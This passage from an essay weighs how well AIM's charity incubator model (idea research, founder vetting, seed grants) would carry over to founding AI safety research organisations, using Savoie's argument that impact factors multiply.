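If ten factors multiply to determine a charity's impact and an incubator gets each one to 0.9, the charity achieves 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of its potential. With a lighter programme that gets each factor to 0.8, it achieves 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, which is less than a third as much. If the factors added up instead, the results would be 90% and 80%.

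The same formula also supports some light programmes. Suppose a founder scores 0.9 on nine factors and 0.45 on the tenth, perhaps because she is an excellent researcher who has never hired anyone. Her group achieves about 17% of its potential. An incubator that raises only the weak factor to 0.9 doubles that to about 35%. Savoie's argument therefore counts against light support for founders who need help with everything, but not against intensive help with the one thing a founder lacks. Halcyon Futures and Constellation's residency come closer to offering the latter.

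One reader asked Savoie about a lighter programme roughly like this, for founders who had money and contacts and would probably start something soon anyway. The reader dropped the idea after considering how charities compete for mid-stage funding. That competition is currently much weaker in AI safety, so the idea may work there.

Savoie's evidence that the factors multiply is weak. He points out that GiveWell's top charities have a lot in common, but he does not compare them with failed charities, which might share the same features. His claim that a few founders produce most of the impact has better support, because it is based on AIM's own records.

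He also asks anyone who wants to run an incubator how many successful projects they have founded, whether they realise the work is unglamorous, and how good they are at spotting people others overlook. He thinks 19 out of 20 people would do better to start something more direct. He credits AIM's early credibility to its team's previous projects.

An equivalent team in AI safety would include someone who had built a respected research group. The critic of Kidd's essay independently made the same point about MATS, arguing that almost none of its staff were great researchers and that this made it harder for them to steer the programme. Kidd doubted that leaders in the field always need a research background, but the critic's concern seems right for an incubator that helps choose research directions.

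Of Savoie's three obstacles, later funding is a smaller problem for AI safety than for global health, and founders are a bigger one. Because the factors multiply, leaving out AIM's research stage is riskier, since nothing else in the programme would catch a worthless idea. Savoie allows that there may be a place for new incubators that give a few organisations extensive help for years, in one area their staff know well.

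### Which parts carry over

The search for missing organisations should carry over to AI safety if specialists do it and look for problems or institutions instead of finished research plans. Muehlhauser's list and Project Tailwind show that funders can already name gaps. AIM's full reports on a single intervention probably won't carry over, because their central calculation needs a measured outcome and the best project may change before the founders finish hiring.

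Vetting people with work tasks should transfer well if research tasks replace AIM's general ones. Testing co-founders on joint projects should also transfer well, as long as the trial lasts months rather than weeks or the co-founders have already worked together. AIM's preference for generalists applies to only one of the two co-founders.

Stipends, fiscal sponsorship and budgeting support are easy to copy, but they may be less useful to AI safety organisations than to AIM's charities. Before he started Apollo, Hobbhahn worried that running the organisation would be the hard part, but he found plenty of good operations staff and outside help. By his figures, a typical AIM seed grant would pay for about one researcher for a year, so an AI safety incubator needs larger first grants and funders who have agreed in advance to consider the groups for further funding.

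Research groups, like policy charities, can also set a stopping point in advance, by choosing an experiment whose result will decide whether they continue. For example, a group might agree to drop its technique if another team cannot reproduce the effect on the next generation of models.
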